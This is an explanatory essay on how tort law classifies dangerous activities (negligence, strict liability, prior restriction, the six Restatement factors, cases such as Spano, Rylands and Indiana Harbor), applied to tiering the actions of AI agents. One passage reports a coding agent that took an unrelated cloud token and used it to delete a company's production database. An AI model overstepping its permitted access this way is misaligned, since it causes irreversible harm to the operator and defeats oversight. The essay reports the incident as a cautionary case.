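# Legal risk classification of activities as a model for tiering AI agent actions

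## Negligence, strict liability, prior restriction and the actions of AI agents

Legal systems sort human activities by the danger they pose to other people and apply different rules to each class. Much of this sorting happens in tort law, which determines when an accident victim can recover money from whoever caused the accident. In the United States, a motorist who hits a cyclist despite driving carefully generally owes nothing, but a firm that cracks the wall of a nearby house while blasting rock generally has to pay for the damage even if it was careful. Safety regulation adds rules, such as permits and bans, that apply before anyone gets hurt.

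An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking its own steps, such as reading a file, writing to a customer or deleting a database. People who build or use agents have to decide in advance which steps an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. Courts have worked on a comparable problem for human activities since the nineteenth century, and economists have since studied it too, so their criteria are an obvious place to look for help.

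### Three rules for one blast

On 27 November 1962, contractors building a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage in Brooklyn. The garage owner, Ann Spano, sued for damage to the building, and a customer sued for damage to a car that was inside for repairs. Neither tried to prove at trial that the contractors had been careless. Under the rule New York's highest court had set in 1893, both claims should have failed without that proof, because the blast had not thrown rocks or other material onto the property.

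The 1893 rule was a rule of negligence: liability only for harm that a failure to take reasonable care causes. The alternative is strict liability, under which whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm it causes even after taking reasonable care. Negligence is the dominant rule, as Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. (How a court decides that an activity is dangerous enough is the subject of the next section.)

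Chief Judge Stanley Fuld moved blasting in New York from negligence to strict liability. The court of 1893 had worried that liability without fault would stop owners from improving their land. Fuld (1969), in *Spano v. Perini Corp*, answered that the plaintiff in the 1893 case had sought only compensation, not a halt to blasting, and that the question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage". A strictly liable firm can keep blasting as long as it pays for the damage. Fuld sent the case back because the contractors still disputed the cause of the damage, which their expert attributed to poor maintenance. The lower appeal court, in the New York Appellate Division's *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), then reversed the order that had taken away the plaintiffs' awards of about $4,400 and $329.

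Negligence and strict liability both apply after the explosion. A prior restriction is any rule that applies before harm occurs, such as a required approval, a licence, a safety standard or a ban. Surface mining in the United States is an example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of explosives*, a certified blaster must prepare and sign a design that shows the drill pattern, the type and amount of explosive and the structures that need protection. The mining company must submit the design before the blast, either with its permit application or at a time the regulator approves, and the regulator may require changes. For houses, the requirement covers blasts within 1,000 feet of any dwelling outside the permit area, according to the copy of the rule on the legal website Chan Robles. Certification requires at least a year of practical experience, an approved course and a test, according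 to the *Citizen's Guide to Coal Mine Blasting*, a leaflet from New Mexico's energy and minerals department (EMNRD). The mine must also keep a record of every blast for at least three years and let the public inspect it.

A legal system can apply these rules together. For example, a regulator may find nothing to change in a firm's blasting plan, but a court may still make the firm pay if the blast damages a house.

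### The Hand formula and the safety barrier

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable care" precise comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. It sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the attendant's absence meant that the barge's owner had failed to take reasonable care.

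Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the owner's duty depend on the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the size *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no figures on any of the three factors, and he ruled only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away.

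The product *PL* is the expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. In an example from Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), a 3% chance of a $100,000 loss is an expected harm of $3,000. That is the average loss per occasion for someone who runs the same risk repeatedly. Shavell adds that *P* should stand for the reduction in probability that a precaution achieves, since few precautions remove a danger altogether. Care is required when its burden is less than the expected harm it removes.

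Shavell's example is again blasting. A firm can put up a safety barrier for $1,000, which reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000. Reasonable care includes this barrier because it costs less than the $5,000 of expected harm it prevents. If a second barrier also cost $1,000 but reduced expected harm by only another $500, reasonable care would not include it. The table gives the firm's expected costs under each liability rule, assuming the court correctly sets the standard of care at one barrier.

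| Barriers | Cost of barriers | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to everyone | Firm's cost under negligence | Firm's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| One | $1,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Two | $2,000 | $14,500 | $16,500 | $2,000 | $16,500 |

Under either rule, a firm that wants to minimise its own costs builds exactly one barrier, which is also the cheapest choice for everyone combined. Under negligence, the neighbours bear the remaining $15,000, because the firm has done all that the court requires. Under strict liability, the firm bears it and will count that sum when deciding whether to blast at all.

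The rules also differ in the information they require. To apply negligence, a court must work out what each precaution would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented and what the firm actually did. Shavell points out that drivers' glances at their mirrors, for instance, are practically impossible to check afterwards. To apply strict liability, a court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. A regulator who reviews blast designs has the hardest job, because they must judge the precautions before the blast, without knowing how it will turn out.

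### AI agents, their actions and the people behind them

A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent carries out more of the task itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs to check in with a person. For example, an employee might ask Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and files the claim in the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

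An agent action is a step in which an AI system reads or changes something outside itself. Fetching the policy and filing the claim are agent actions, but working out that a taxi fare belongs under "travel" is not, because the system neither reads nor changes anything outside itself. Engineers often count actions as "tool calls", which are the requests a model sends to a program such as a calendar, a payment service or a file system.

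Most of these calls are harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 of them from the company's business customers, relying mostly on Claude itself to classify them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement of human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. The figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. They are weak evidence of the proportions in other fields, such as banking.

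A single bad decision by an AI agent can do a lot of damage. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a business consultant, describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

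Several parties were involved in that deletion. Anthropic was the developer, which made the model, and PocketOS was the operator, which deployed the agent. The user is the person who gives the agent instructions, in a case like this an employee of the operator. Someone who runs an agent at home is both operator and user. Cursor provided the coding product that wraps the model in instructions and tools. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes such "agent providers" from the providers of the underlying model, because the two may have had very different opportunities to prevent an accident.

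No one can sue the agent itself. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on others. Some American states have written the same premise into statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which argues that such laws are premature, lists Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

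Who pays instead is much less settled. In the United States, Gabison and Xian explain, a court that treats an agent as a product will usually apply strict liability to the companies that supplied it. A court that treats the agent's work as a service will ask whether someone failed to take reasonable care, for example by choosing an unsuitable agent or by not supervising it. The choice between strict liability and negligence that arose over the Brooklyn blast therefore arises again for software. In English law, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce's experts think a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input.

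### Action tiers

If the agent cannot pay damages, the threat of liability can affect its conduct only through the people who build it, configure it and decide what it can access. One of the main ways they can control its conduct is to divide its actions into tiers, where all the actions in a tier share one rule.

An AI assistant in a small firm's office might have three tiers of actions. In the first, "run", it acts without telling anyone, such as when it looks up a free hour in the calendar. In the second, "run and report", it acts alone but leaves a notice that a person can check, such as when it moves an internal meeting. In the third, "ask first", it waits for someone's consent, such as before it pays an invoice. The firm could add a fourth tier, "never", for actions such as changing the assistant's own permissions. Some products already offer similar settings. Anthropic's let a user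 always allow Claude to read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Two of these tiers resemble rules on blasting. "Ask first" is a prior restriction, like the duty to submit a design to the regulator before the blast, and "run and report" resembles the duty to keep a record of every blast. Negligence and strict liability don't correspond to any tier, because they determine who owes compensation, and that question can arise in any tier. An operator may owe compensation for a payment that the assistant made freely, and perhaps also for one that a tired employee approved. The legal classes therefore do not translate one by one into tiers, but the reasoning that puts an activity in one class or another might carry over.

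Requiring an agent to ask before every action takes time, and people who face one request after another sometimes stop reading them, as Anthropic concedes about its own products. Among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, newcomers let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they still supervise it, but more by stepping in while it works than by approving actions beforehand.

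A request for approval is a precaution with a burden, so the Hand formula applies to it as it does to a barrier. Suppose that checking a $5,000 payment takes a dollar's worth of an employee's time and lowers the chance that the money goes to the wrong account from 0.2% to 0.1%. The check removes $5 of expected harm for $1, so the assistant should ask. It should not ask before reading a calendar if the expected harm of doing so is one cent, because the request would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

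The arithmetic is easy because the numbers are invented, but operators seldom know such probabilities. The formula also takes the activity for granted. It compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit, but does not cover whether the assistant should be making payments at all, or how many thousand a day. It also leaves out whether the firm could make good the loss if a payment went badly wrong. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises the same kind of difficulty with a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The example raises the questions of when such an agent has to come back for consent and who is liable if it causes harm along the way.

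American politicians are arguing over a version of this choice. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubted that existing US law covers agents that go rogue, and members of Congress drafted bills. Anyone who has to configure an agent faces the choice for each action. Which features of an action should decide its tier, and can the law's long practice of sorting activities supply them?

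## How courts decide that an activity is abnormally dangerous

American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous using a series of tests that began with a flooded coal mine in England in the 1860s and reached its latest form in 2010. Whoever carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Danger is central to every version of the test, but lawyers have changed their minds several times about what else should count, such as where the activity takes place, how useful it is and how many people do it.

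### A reservoir above old mine shafts

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The site was above a disused coal mine with five vertical shafts full of soil and rubbish. The engineer and the contractor noticed the shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. The weight of the water broke through, and the water ran along the old passages into the working mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. Fletcher sued the mill owners, who had taken no part in the work and did not know of any weakness in the site.

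Justice Blackburn held the mill owners liable anyway in the lower court. He wrote that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", whether the thing is water, cattle, sewage or fumes. The House of Lords upheld that result in *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1868, but Lord Cairns stated the rule more narrowly. He reasoned that the mill owners were liable because they had put their land to a "non-natural use" by bringing in water that was not there before. If the water had gathered through ordinary use of the land, Fletcher would have been responsible for putting up a barrier against it.

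Cairns did not make clear what "non-natural" meant. Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* recounts that later English judges took it to mean unusual, or out of place in its surroundings. American judges were divided over the doctrine itself. Two states accepted it almost at once, but New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s. By the 1930s, close to half of the states had adopted some form of it.

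### From two conditions to six factors and back

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, writes Restatements to bring order to that kind of disagreement. Each Restatement condenses the decisions of many courts into numbered rules with explanatory comments. The rules are not binding until a court adopts them. Maryland's highest court adopted the Institute's second test for dangerous activities in 1969, when it was still a draft. Maine's highest court adopted it only in 2009, in a blasting case that Open Casebook reproduces.

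The First Restatement, drafted under Francis Bohlen's lead, set two conditions in 1938 for calling an activity "ultrahazardous". The activity had to be one that "necessarily involves a risk of serious harm" that even the utmost care cannot eliminate, and it could not be "a matter of common usage". An activity was in common usage if most people, or many people in the community, customarily did it, so driving a car counted but blasting did not.

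Neither condition had much support in earlier decisions. Boston found that the victims in the handful of cases Bohlen relied on had not proved carelessness and did not have to, but that no judge had asked them to show that care would have been useless. Shavell argues that the advisers to the First Restatement devised the common-usage condition themselves. Bohlen also left out where the activity takes place, which the English judges had treated as central, so his rule treated dynamite the same in a desert as in a city.

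William Prosser, who led the work on the Second Restatement, wanted the definition to take location into account again. His 1958 draft renamed the category "abnormally dangerous" and required that the activity be inappropriate to its location. It also replaced "utmost care" with "reasonable care", because Prosser thought that hardly anything except atomic energy remains dangerous under the utmost care. His advisers then pointed out that nuclear fission is dangerous anywhere, whereas a water tank is dangerous only in the wrong place. Prosser could not write a definition that covered both, so he turned the conditions into factors for a judge to weigh. In 1964 he told the Institute's members that he did "not like this section" because it was so indefinite, but they approved it.

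Section 520 of the Second Restatement, published in 1977, contains six factors:

- (a) "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their chattels, meaning movable property;
- (b) "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great", which concerns the size of the harm where (a) concerns its probability;
- (c) "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care";
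- (d) how far the activity "is not a matter of common usage", with much the same meaning as in 1938;
- (e) "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on", Prosser's version of non-natural use;
- (f) how far the activity's dangers outweigh its "value to the community".

The judge, not the jury, weighs these factors. According to the official comment, no factor is indispensable, and one alone is not necessarily enough. But Boston read roughly 100 decisions, most of them from after 1980, and found that victims rarely won and that factor (c) nearly always decided the matter. Judges rejected strict liability whenever they believed that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, usually without evidence on the point. Boston calls this the "negligence barrier".

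The Third Restatement returned to two conditions in 2010. Under section 20, in the wording Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students, an abnormally dangerous activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when "all actors" take reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". "All actors" includes potential victims, so the first condition would fail if neighbours could avoid most of the harm with a little care of their own.

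Place and value no longer have clauses of their own. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, welcomed the change and called the six-factor test "spongy and indeterminate". The drafters rejected value explicitly. In their view it helps to decide whether carrying on the activity is negligent in the first place, but once the answer is no, it has little bearing on who should pay for the accidents. Blasting is very useful, and blasters pay all the same. (The case for and against counting value comes later.)

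Not all courts have adopted the newer test. Maryland courts were still applying the Second Restatement's six factors in 2016, and the Washington Court of Appeals also relied on the Second Restatement in *Schuck v. Beck*.

### The reasons behind the test

The Second Restatement gave almost no reasons for its rule. Simons complains that its comments mostly paraphrase the rule. The comments to the Third Restatement are much fuller, and Simons finds six reasons in them.

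Two of the reasons for strict liability concern incentives. The first is that an explosion can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, so a careless blaster may escape a negligence claim. Strict liability prevents this by removing the need to prove carelessness. The drafters thought this a weak argument because courts already have a milder remedy, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. The second reason concerns the activity level, which is how often or how much someone carries out an activity, rather than how carefully. A court can seldom judge whether a firm should have blasted on a given site at all, but a strictly liable firm has to weigh that for itself, as in the barrier example.

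The drafters put more weight on fairness. Motorists endanger one another about equally, but someone who keeps a tiger imposes a risk on the neighbours that they do not impose in return. This one-sided risk is the best-known argument for strict liability. The benefit can also be one-sided, as when a blasting firm endangers other people's houses for its own advantage. Simons thinks this reason helps explain an exception to the rule. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and mauls someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor who came to see the tiger has to prove negligence.

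Simons rejects a fifth reason for strict liability, which is that the blaster is the only real cause of the harm and the homeowner merely owns a house nearby. A driver who has a heart attack at the wheel and hits a pedestrian is the sole cause in the same everyday sense, yet courts do not hold that driver strictly liable. The pedestrian's presence is also a cause, in that the injury would not have happened without it. Anyone who ignores that cause is assuming that the pedestrian had a right to be there unharmed, and Simons thinks the argument should start from such rights.

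The last reason is the community's sense of fairness. People accept familiar risks more easily than new ones, and the drafters thought the law should respect that. They also cite a study of American cattle owners, who thought it right to pay for damage by straying animals even where the law did not require it. Simons gives this sense of fairness some weight but wants judges to ask whether it is well founded. The drafters refused to add a seventh reason, that businesses can spread a loss over many customers. They noted that a blasting firm may be small and the homeowner may have insurance.

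Simons mainly objects that these reasons would justify far more strict liability than the rules allow. Drivers impose a one-sided risk on people who never drive, and the benefit goes to those inside the car. But driving is common, so negligence governs it. The same reasoning would also justify strict liability for golf balls that fly off the course and ambulances that hit someone on the way to an emergency, but the law does not impose it on either. In some states, blasting is the only activity that qualifies as abnormally dangerous.

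Simons offers several explanations for the gap. One is that Restatement drafters start with what courts have decided and look for justifications afterwards, so the justifications are bound to fit the rules loosely. Another is that judges and legislators seem to accept strict liability more readily when it costs little. About half of the states, for instance, impose it by statute for dog bites, which are seldom very serious. Simons admits that the point about cost is conjecture. If it is right, the legal category is narrow partly because liability would be expensive, and not only because few activities are dangerous enough. In that case, applying the law's reasons to other kinds of action would class many more of them as dangerous than applying its rules would.

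### Explosives, fireworks, crop spray and petrol

Explosives are the easiest case. On 7 December 1973, a magazine holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up outside Anchorage, damaging buildings within two miles and a few farther away. Thieves had set it off to hide an earlier theft. The nearest building that didn't contain explosives was 3,820 feet away. The companies responsible argued that the federal government had reserved the land for storing explosives, that the site complied with federal regulations and that the community needed a supply nearby.

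In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska considered the six factors, found five of them present and the suitability of the place debatable, and then declined to use the test. The court thought that weighing degrees of risk and the merits of a location was too much like a negligence inquiry, and more than a century of decisions had already settled the question for explosives. It saw no reason why a homesteader in a remote part of the state should have a weaker claim than a family in town. The companies also could not avoid liability by blaming the thieves, because intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before and an explosion was the very danger that storing explosives created.

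One judge agreed with the outcome but would have kept the factors. Colorado and New Mexico, unlike Alaska, apply strict liability to stored explosives only when the site is unsuitable. A flat rule is easier to apply and to predict. The factors let a court make allowance for a well-chosen site, but they require the parties to argue about the site in every case.

Judges can disagree about how the six factors apply to the same activity, as they have with fireworks. On 4 July 1987, a mortar tube was knocked over during a public display at a fairground in Puyallup, Washington. Its shell flew 500 feet parallel to the ground and exploded near the crowd, setting Danny Klein's clothes on fire and seriously injuring his eyes. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corp* (1991), the majority of the Supreme Court of Washington held the fireworks company strictly liable under the six factors. Three judges agreed that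 the company had to pay, but only because a state statute required it. They thought the factors weighed against strict liability. An Illinois appeals court had similar doubts in 1998, according to an opinion reprinted in CALI's *Distinguishing Strict Liability from Negligence (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of a law-school casebook.

| Factor | Washington, majority | Washington, concurrence | Illinois |
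|---|---|---|---|
| (a) High risk | Present | Present | Present |
| (b) Great harm | Present | Present | Present |
| (c) Care cannot eliminate the risk | Present | Absent, because safety rules reduce the risk enough | Absent, because care reduces the risk significantly |
| (d) Not in common usage | Present, because few people set off displays | Absent, because crowds watch them | Absent, because many people watch and many towns hold them |
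| (e) Wrong place | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| (f) Danger outweighs value | Absent | Absent, and the value counts against strict liability | Absent |

The judges in Washington agreed on the facts in the table, and both camps cited the state's detailed rules on fireworks, which included an examination for operators and insurance of at least $1 million per event. The majority saw the rules as evidence of how dangerous displays are, while the concurring judges saw them as evidence that the legislature had the danger under control. The factors do not determine which reading is right. A company that used them to sort an AI agent's actions would face the same problem, since a strict approval procedure can be a sign that an action is dangerous or a reason to regard it as safe.

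Courts are also split on spraying crops from the air. Lashmet and Zetzsche (2020), in *50-State Survey*, found that of about 27 jurisdictions that had addressed strict liability for drifting pesticide, eight impose it and 19 do not. Louisiana's courts have held sprayers liable even when they used modern methods with care. Kansas rejected strict liability because its legislature had already chosen negligence, and Arkansas ruled in 2004 that spraying a widely used weedkiller was not ultrahazardous. Oregon imposes strict liability for spraying from the air but not from the ground.

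The harm from crop dusting depends partly on who lives next door. Patrick and Dorothy Langan grew organic food in Washington, and their growers' association let members sell food as organic only if its pesticide residue was no more than a tenth of the federal limit, according to Petersen's summary of *Langan v. Valicopters, Inc*. When a neighbouring farm hired a firm to spray for beetles, drift too slight to matter to an ordinary farm could cost the Langans their organic label. Washington's highest court held the sprayers strictly liable in 1977. According to the *Langan* opinion, most courts that had held crop dusters liable relied on negligence, but legal writers had noticed that the reasoning in some of those decisions looked more like strict liability. The count of 8 to 19 may therefore exaggerate how differently the states treat sprayers in practice.

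Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness, unless the work is "inherently dangerous". In the survey, 16 of the roughly 20 jurisdictions that had considered aerial spraying put it in this category. Alabama's highest court ruled in a single case in 1976 that aerial spraying was inherently dangerous but not ultrahazardous. The two rulings are consistent because the labels have different consequences. The first stops a landowner from passing responsibility for carelessness to a contractor, while the second would have made people pay even for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Judges require more danger before they impose the heavier consequence, so it makes little sense to ask whether an activity is "dangerous" without knowing what will follow from the answer.

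Whether storing petrol counts as abnormally dangerous depends largely on how a court describes the activity. In 1969 Maryland's highest court held the owners of a petrol station strictly liable for polluting a family's well. The judges accepted that petrol stations in general pose no particular danger, but this one had a large tank right beside the family's only source of water. Boston found that most courts describe the activity more broadly, as storing petroleum underground, which reasonable care can make safe. No amount of care would make it safe if courts defined it as storing petroleum in leaking tanks.

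Judges have also disagreed about transport. Washington's highest court decided in 1972 that hauling petrol on public highways is abnormally dangerous. Official guidance from the Illinois Courts, which still uses the word "ultrahazardous", cites decisions that rejected strict liability for a rail shipment of a toxic chemical and for a warehouse of flammable chemicals.

### Only the harm that made the activity dangerous

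Section 519 of the Second Restatement limits strict liability to the kind of harm whose possibility makes an activity abnormally dangerous. The Restatement illustrates the same limit with a tame bear. Its owner is strictly liable if it bites someone. But if the bear escapes and falls asleep on a road, and a careful motorist runs into it in the dark, the owner is liable only if negligent, because a sleeping bear is no more dangerous to a car than a sleeping cow.

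This limit came up in Maryland after a church hired a professional company for a fireworks display in September 2012. The company had a permit and no shells malfunctioned, but the noise panicked Andrew Toms's dairy cows in a barn more than 300 feet away. They stampeded, four died, and Toms sued. One lower court held that fireworks are abnormally dangerous because of the explosions, but that damage from noise is not the kind of harm that makes them so. *Fireworks -> noise -> stampede in dairy barn -> 4 dead cows*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, defends similar reasoning, arguing that if fireworks are abnormally dangerous, it is because of fire. Maryland's highest court also ruled against Toms in 2016, but on the broader ground that lawful fireworks displays are not abnormally dangerous.

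An activity is classed under strict liability because of a particular danger, and its other risks remain under the ordinary rule of negligence. A firm that blasts rock is strictly liable for walls cracked by the blasting, but if one of its vans hits a cyclist on the way to the site, negligence applies as it would to any other van.

### Rules in other countries

French courts base strict liability on things rather than activities. The civil code makes people responsible for harm caused by things in their keeping, and Shavell reports that the courts have read "things" so broadly that strict liability has become more important than negligence. In the leading case, *Jand'heur* (1930), a department store's delivery truck hit a girl. The court applied strict liability even though driving is an ordinary activity and nobody could show that the driver had been careless. In Germany, the civil code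 is almost entirely about fault, and strict liability comes from separate statutes.

Article 2050 of the Italian civil code falls between negligence and strict liability because it reverses the burden of proof. Anyone who causes harm through an activity that is dangerous in itself, or because of the means employed, must pay unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to prevent it. This rule would have helped Danny Klein, who could not prove why the shell misfired because the explosion had destroyed the evidence. A fireworks company could still have escaped liability in Italy if it had thorough records of its precautions, which were no defense in Washington.

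Shavell surveyed the law of many countries and concluded that only the United States exempts dangerous activities from strict liability because they are common. English law partly supports this conclusion. In a 1994 case about a tannery that had polluted a city's water, the House of Lords remarked that storing large quantities of chemicals on industrial premises was "an almost classic case of non-natural use", however common it was among tanneries. But English judges had earlier excluded the "ordinary use of the land" from the rule in *Rylands*, which also protects many common activities, so the difference from American law is smaller than Shavell suggests.

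The Principles of European Tort Law, which a group of scholars published in 2005 as a possible basis for a common European law, come much closer to the American test. Under Article 5:101, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk despite all due care and is not a matter of common usage. The Principles show that the common-usage condition has support outside the United States, though they do not refute Shavell's claim about countries because they are not the law of any country. The condition is also less restrictive in the Principles, because Article 5:102 allows national laws to impose strict liability on dangerous activities that do not count as abnormally dangerous.

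## Risk that remains after reasonable care

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Raw danger is the expected harm before anyone takes precautions. In the earlier blasting example, the raw danger was $20,000 and the residual risk with one barrier was $15,000, so care removed only a quarter of the expected harm. If the barrier had reduced the expected harm to $50, there would have been little case for strict liability, even though the dynamite would have been just as powerful. A comment in the Third Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, treats blasting as the model case because debris and concussion are likely to do harm even if the blaster takes every reasonable precaution.

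When care can control a danger, negligence law responds by requiring more care. In a 2015 Washington case included in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, Rodney MacHugh kept a ram on a friend's land. He had picked it as the friendliest of three, and it caused no trouble for a month. Then it knocked down the friend, 82-year-old Jay Rhodes, and butted him for up to half an hour, putting him in hospital for 16 days. Rhodes refused to accuse MacHugh of carelessness and argued that anyone who owns a ram should be strictly liable. The court accepted that rams are more dangerous than ewes but ruled against him, partly because the law already requires rams' owners to take greater precautions. Rhodes's injuries were part of the risk that remains after reasonable care, and under negligence law he had to bear the loss himself.

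### The leaking tank car

The best-known American decision on residual risk concerns acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make acrylic fibres. It is poisonous, flammable above about −1°C and possibly carcinogenic. On 2 January 1979 American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of it into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana, bound for another Cyanamid plant in New Jersey. The Missouri Pacific Railroad took the car to the Blue Island yard outside Chicago, which belonged to the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, a small switching line. Another railroad was to collect the car there.

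The rail car arrived on the morning of 9 January, and a walking inspection revealed no problems. About four hours later, two workers saw liquid pouring out of the bottom. According to the trial judge's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (Moran, 1987), the outlet pipe had snapped at an old weld. The workers could not get the cap back on, and the railroad's safety rules forbade them to climb onto the car while it stood on a live track. Once the car was on a siding, half a turn of a wheel on top closed the main valve and stopped the leak. The valve had been open, with one nut missing and another loose, inside a box that nobody had opened since Cyanamid sealed it in Louisiana. Up to 4,000 gallons had escaped, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The groundwater contained 8,000 parts per million of acrylonitrile, when the state considered anything above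 10 highly unsafe. The railroad had to spend $981,022.75 cleaning up the site.

The railroad sued Cyanamid for that sum. It claimed that Cyanamid had been careless with the car, and that shipping acrylonitrile through Chicago was abnormally dangerous, which would make Cyanamid liable even if it had been careful. Moran thought the negligence claim looked very solid and wondered why the railroad had not asked him to rule on it. He decided the strict liability claim in the railroad's favour, mainly because the shipment had gone through a metropolitan area. In 1990 a federal appeals court reversed his decision, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner that Open Casebook also reprints.

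### Posner's argument

Posner treated negligence as the normal rule. He reasoned that the threat of a negligence suit is enough when people can avoid an activity's hazards by being careful. Strict liability becomes useful when care cannot prevent an accident but moving the activity, or doing less of it, can. His model case dates from 1822, when a balloonist landed by accident in a New York vegetable garden and the crowd that rushed to help trampled the crop. Balloonists at the time could not control exactly where they landed, so greater care would not have prevented the damage, but flying outside the city would have.

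Posner thought the tank car was different because acrylonitrile does not corrode valves. In his view, the leak came from carelessness by Cyanamid, the Missouri Pacific, the switching line or the car's owner. The trial judge had found that shipping large quantities of anything carries an inevitable risk. Posner called that a truism and asked how likely such a spill is if people take due care. He had seen nothing to suggest that a carefully maintained car posed more than a negligible danger.

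Strict liability might still have pushed shippers to send chemicals around Chicago. Posner doubted that this would help, because railway lines meet in cities and a detour may be longer or use poorer track. Suppose the city route carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 million spill, for an expected harm of $100. A detour that halves the damage but raises the chance to 1 in 4,000 has an expected harm of $125. Posner also thought Cyanamid was the wrong party to give this incentive to, because manufacturers are unlikely to become experts in railroading. The railroad's theory would also have made the shippers of at least 52 other materials strictly liable, because acrylonitrile ranked 53rd in hazard among the 125 hazardous materials that American railways carried in the largest volumes.

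Industry groups supporting Cyanamid predicted "devastating" effects if it lost. Posner pointed out that this contradicted Cyanamid's own case, because if care prevents nearly all spills, strict liability adds very little to anyone's insurance bill.

His argument depends most on the claim that negligence law could deal with this leak, and the next stage of the case casts doubt on it. Sykes (2007) reports in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* that when the railroad went back to the trial court and asked for judgment on its negligence claim, the court refused. Cyanamid had offered some evidence that debris on the track or vandalism had damaged the car. Even if somebody had been careless, the railroad could not easily show who. Negligence law is a weak deterrent for an accident like this, which care would have prevented but several parties could have caused.

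Sykes, a law professor, thinks the outcome is sensible but finds a gap in the reasoning about residual risk. If care removes the whole risk, negligence and strict liability lead people to take the same precautions, which gives no reason to prefer either rule. If a large risk remains, the choice matters more because it decides who bears that risk. But the size of the risk does not show that the injurer should bear it, since victims who receive full compensation lose their reason to move or adapt. No New Yorker would have given up gardening because of stray balloons, so only the balloonist's conduct was worth influencing. People do, however, decide whether to live next to a rail yard. Posner suggested that at Blue Island the houses might be out of place, and compared them to a home between the runways at O'Hare airport. Sykes thinks that weighing the two sides' possible adjustments there would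 be pure speculation, and he would keep negligence only because it is the default.

The Third Restatement identifies four problems with Posner's opinion, according to Simons, and criticises it in particular for leaving out every ethical argument for strict liability. The ethical case is strong for the 3,000 people who had to leave their homes because of somebody else's cargo, but much weaker for the railroad, which let such cars into its yard for a fee. The railroad resembles a zoo visitor who cannot claim strict liability when a tiger attacks, and Sykes would have preferred to dismiss its claim on the ground that it had accepted the risk. That ruling would have left open whether a homeowner whose well was contaminated should have to prove who loosened the nuts.

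### The petrol tanker in Olympia

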